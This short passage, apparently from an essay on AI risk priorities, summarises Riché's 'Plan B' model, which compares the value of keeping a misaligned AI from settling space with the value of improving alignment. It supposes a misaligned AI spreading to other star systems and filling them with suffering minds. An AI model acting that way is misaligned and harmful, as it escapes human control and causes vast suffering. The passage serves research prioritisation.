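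The hypothesis also supports trying to influence what a misaligned AI does, which Riché calls Plan B. In his simplified model, preventing such an AI from settling space goes from worthless to a little over half as valuable as improving alignment, if alignment has a 50% chance of success. If that chance is 1%, it is worth about a fifth as much. An AI that never leaves Earth can't fill other star systems with suffering minds, so people who want to prevent suffering could support this research, as could people who want to leave room for better civilisations.
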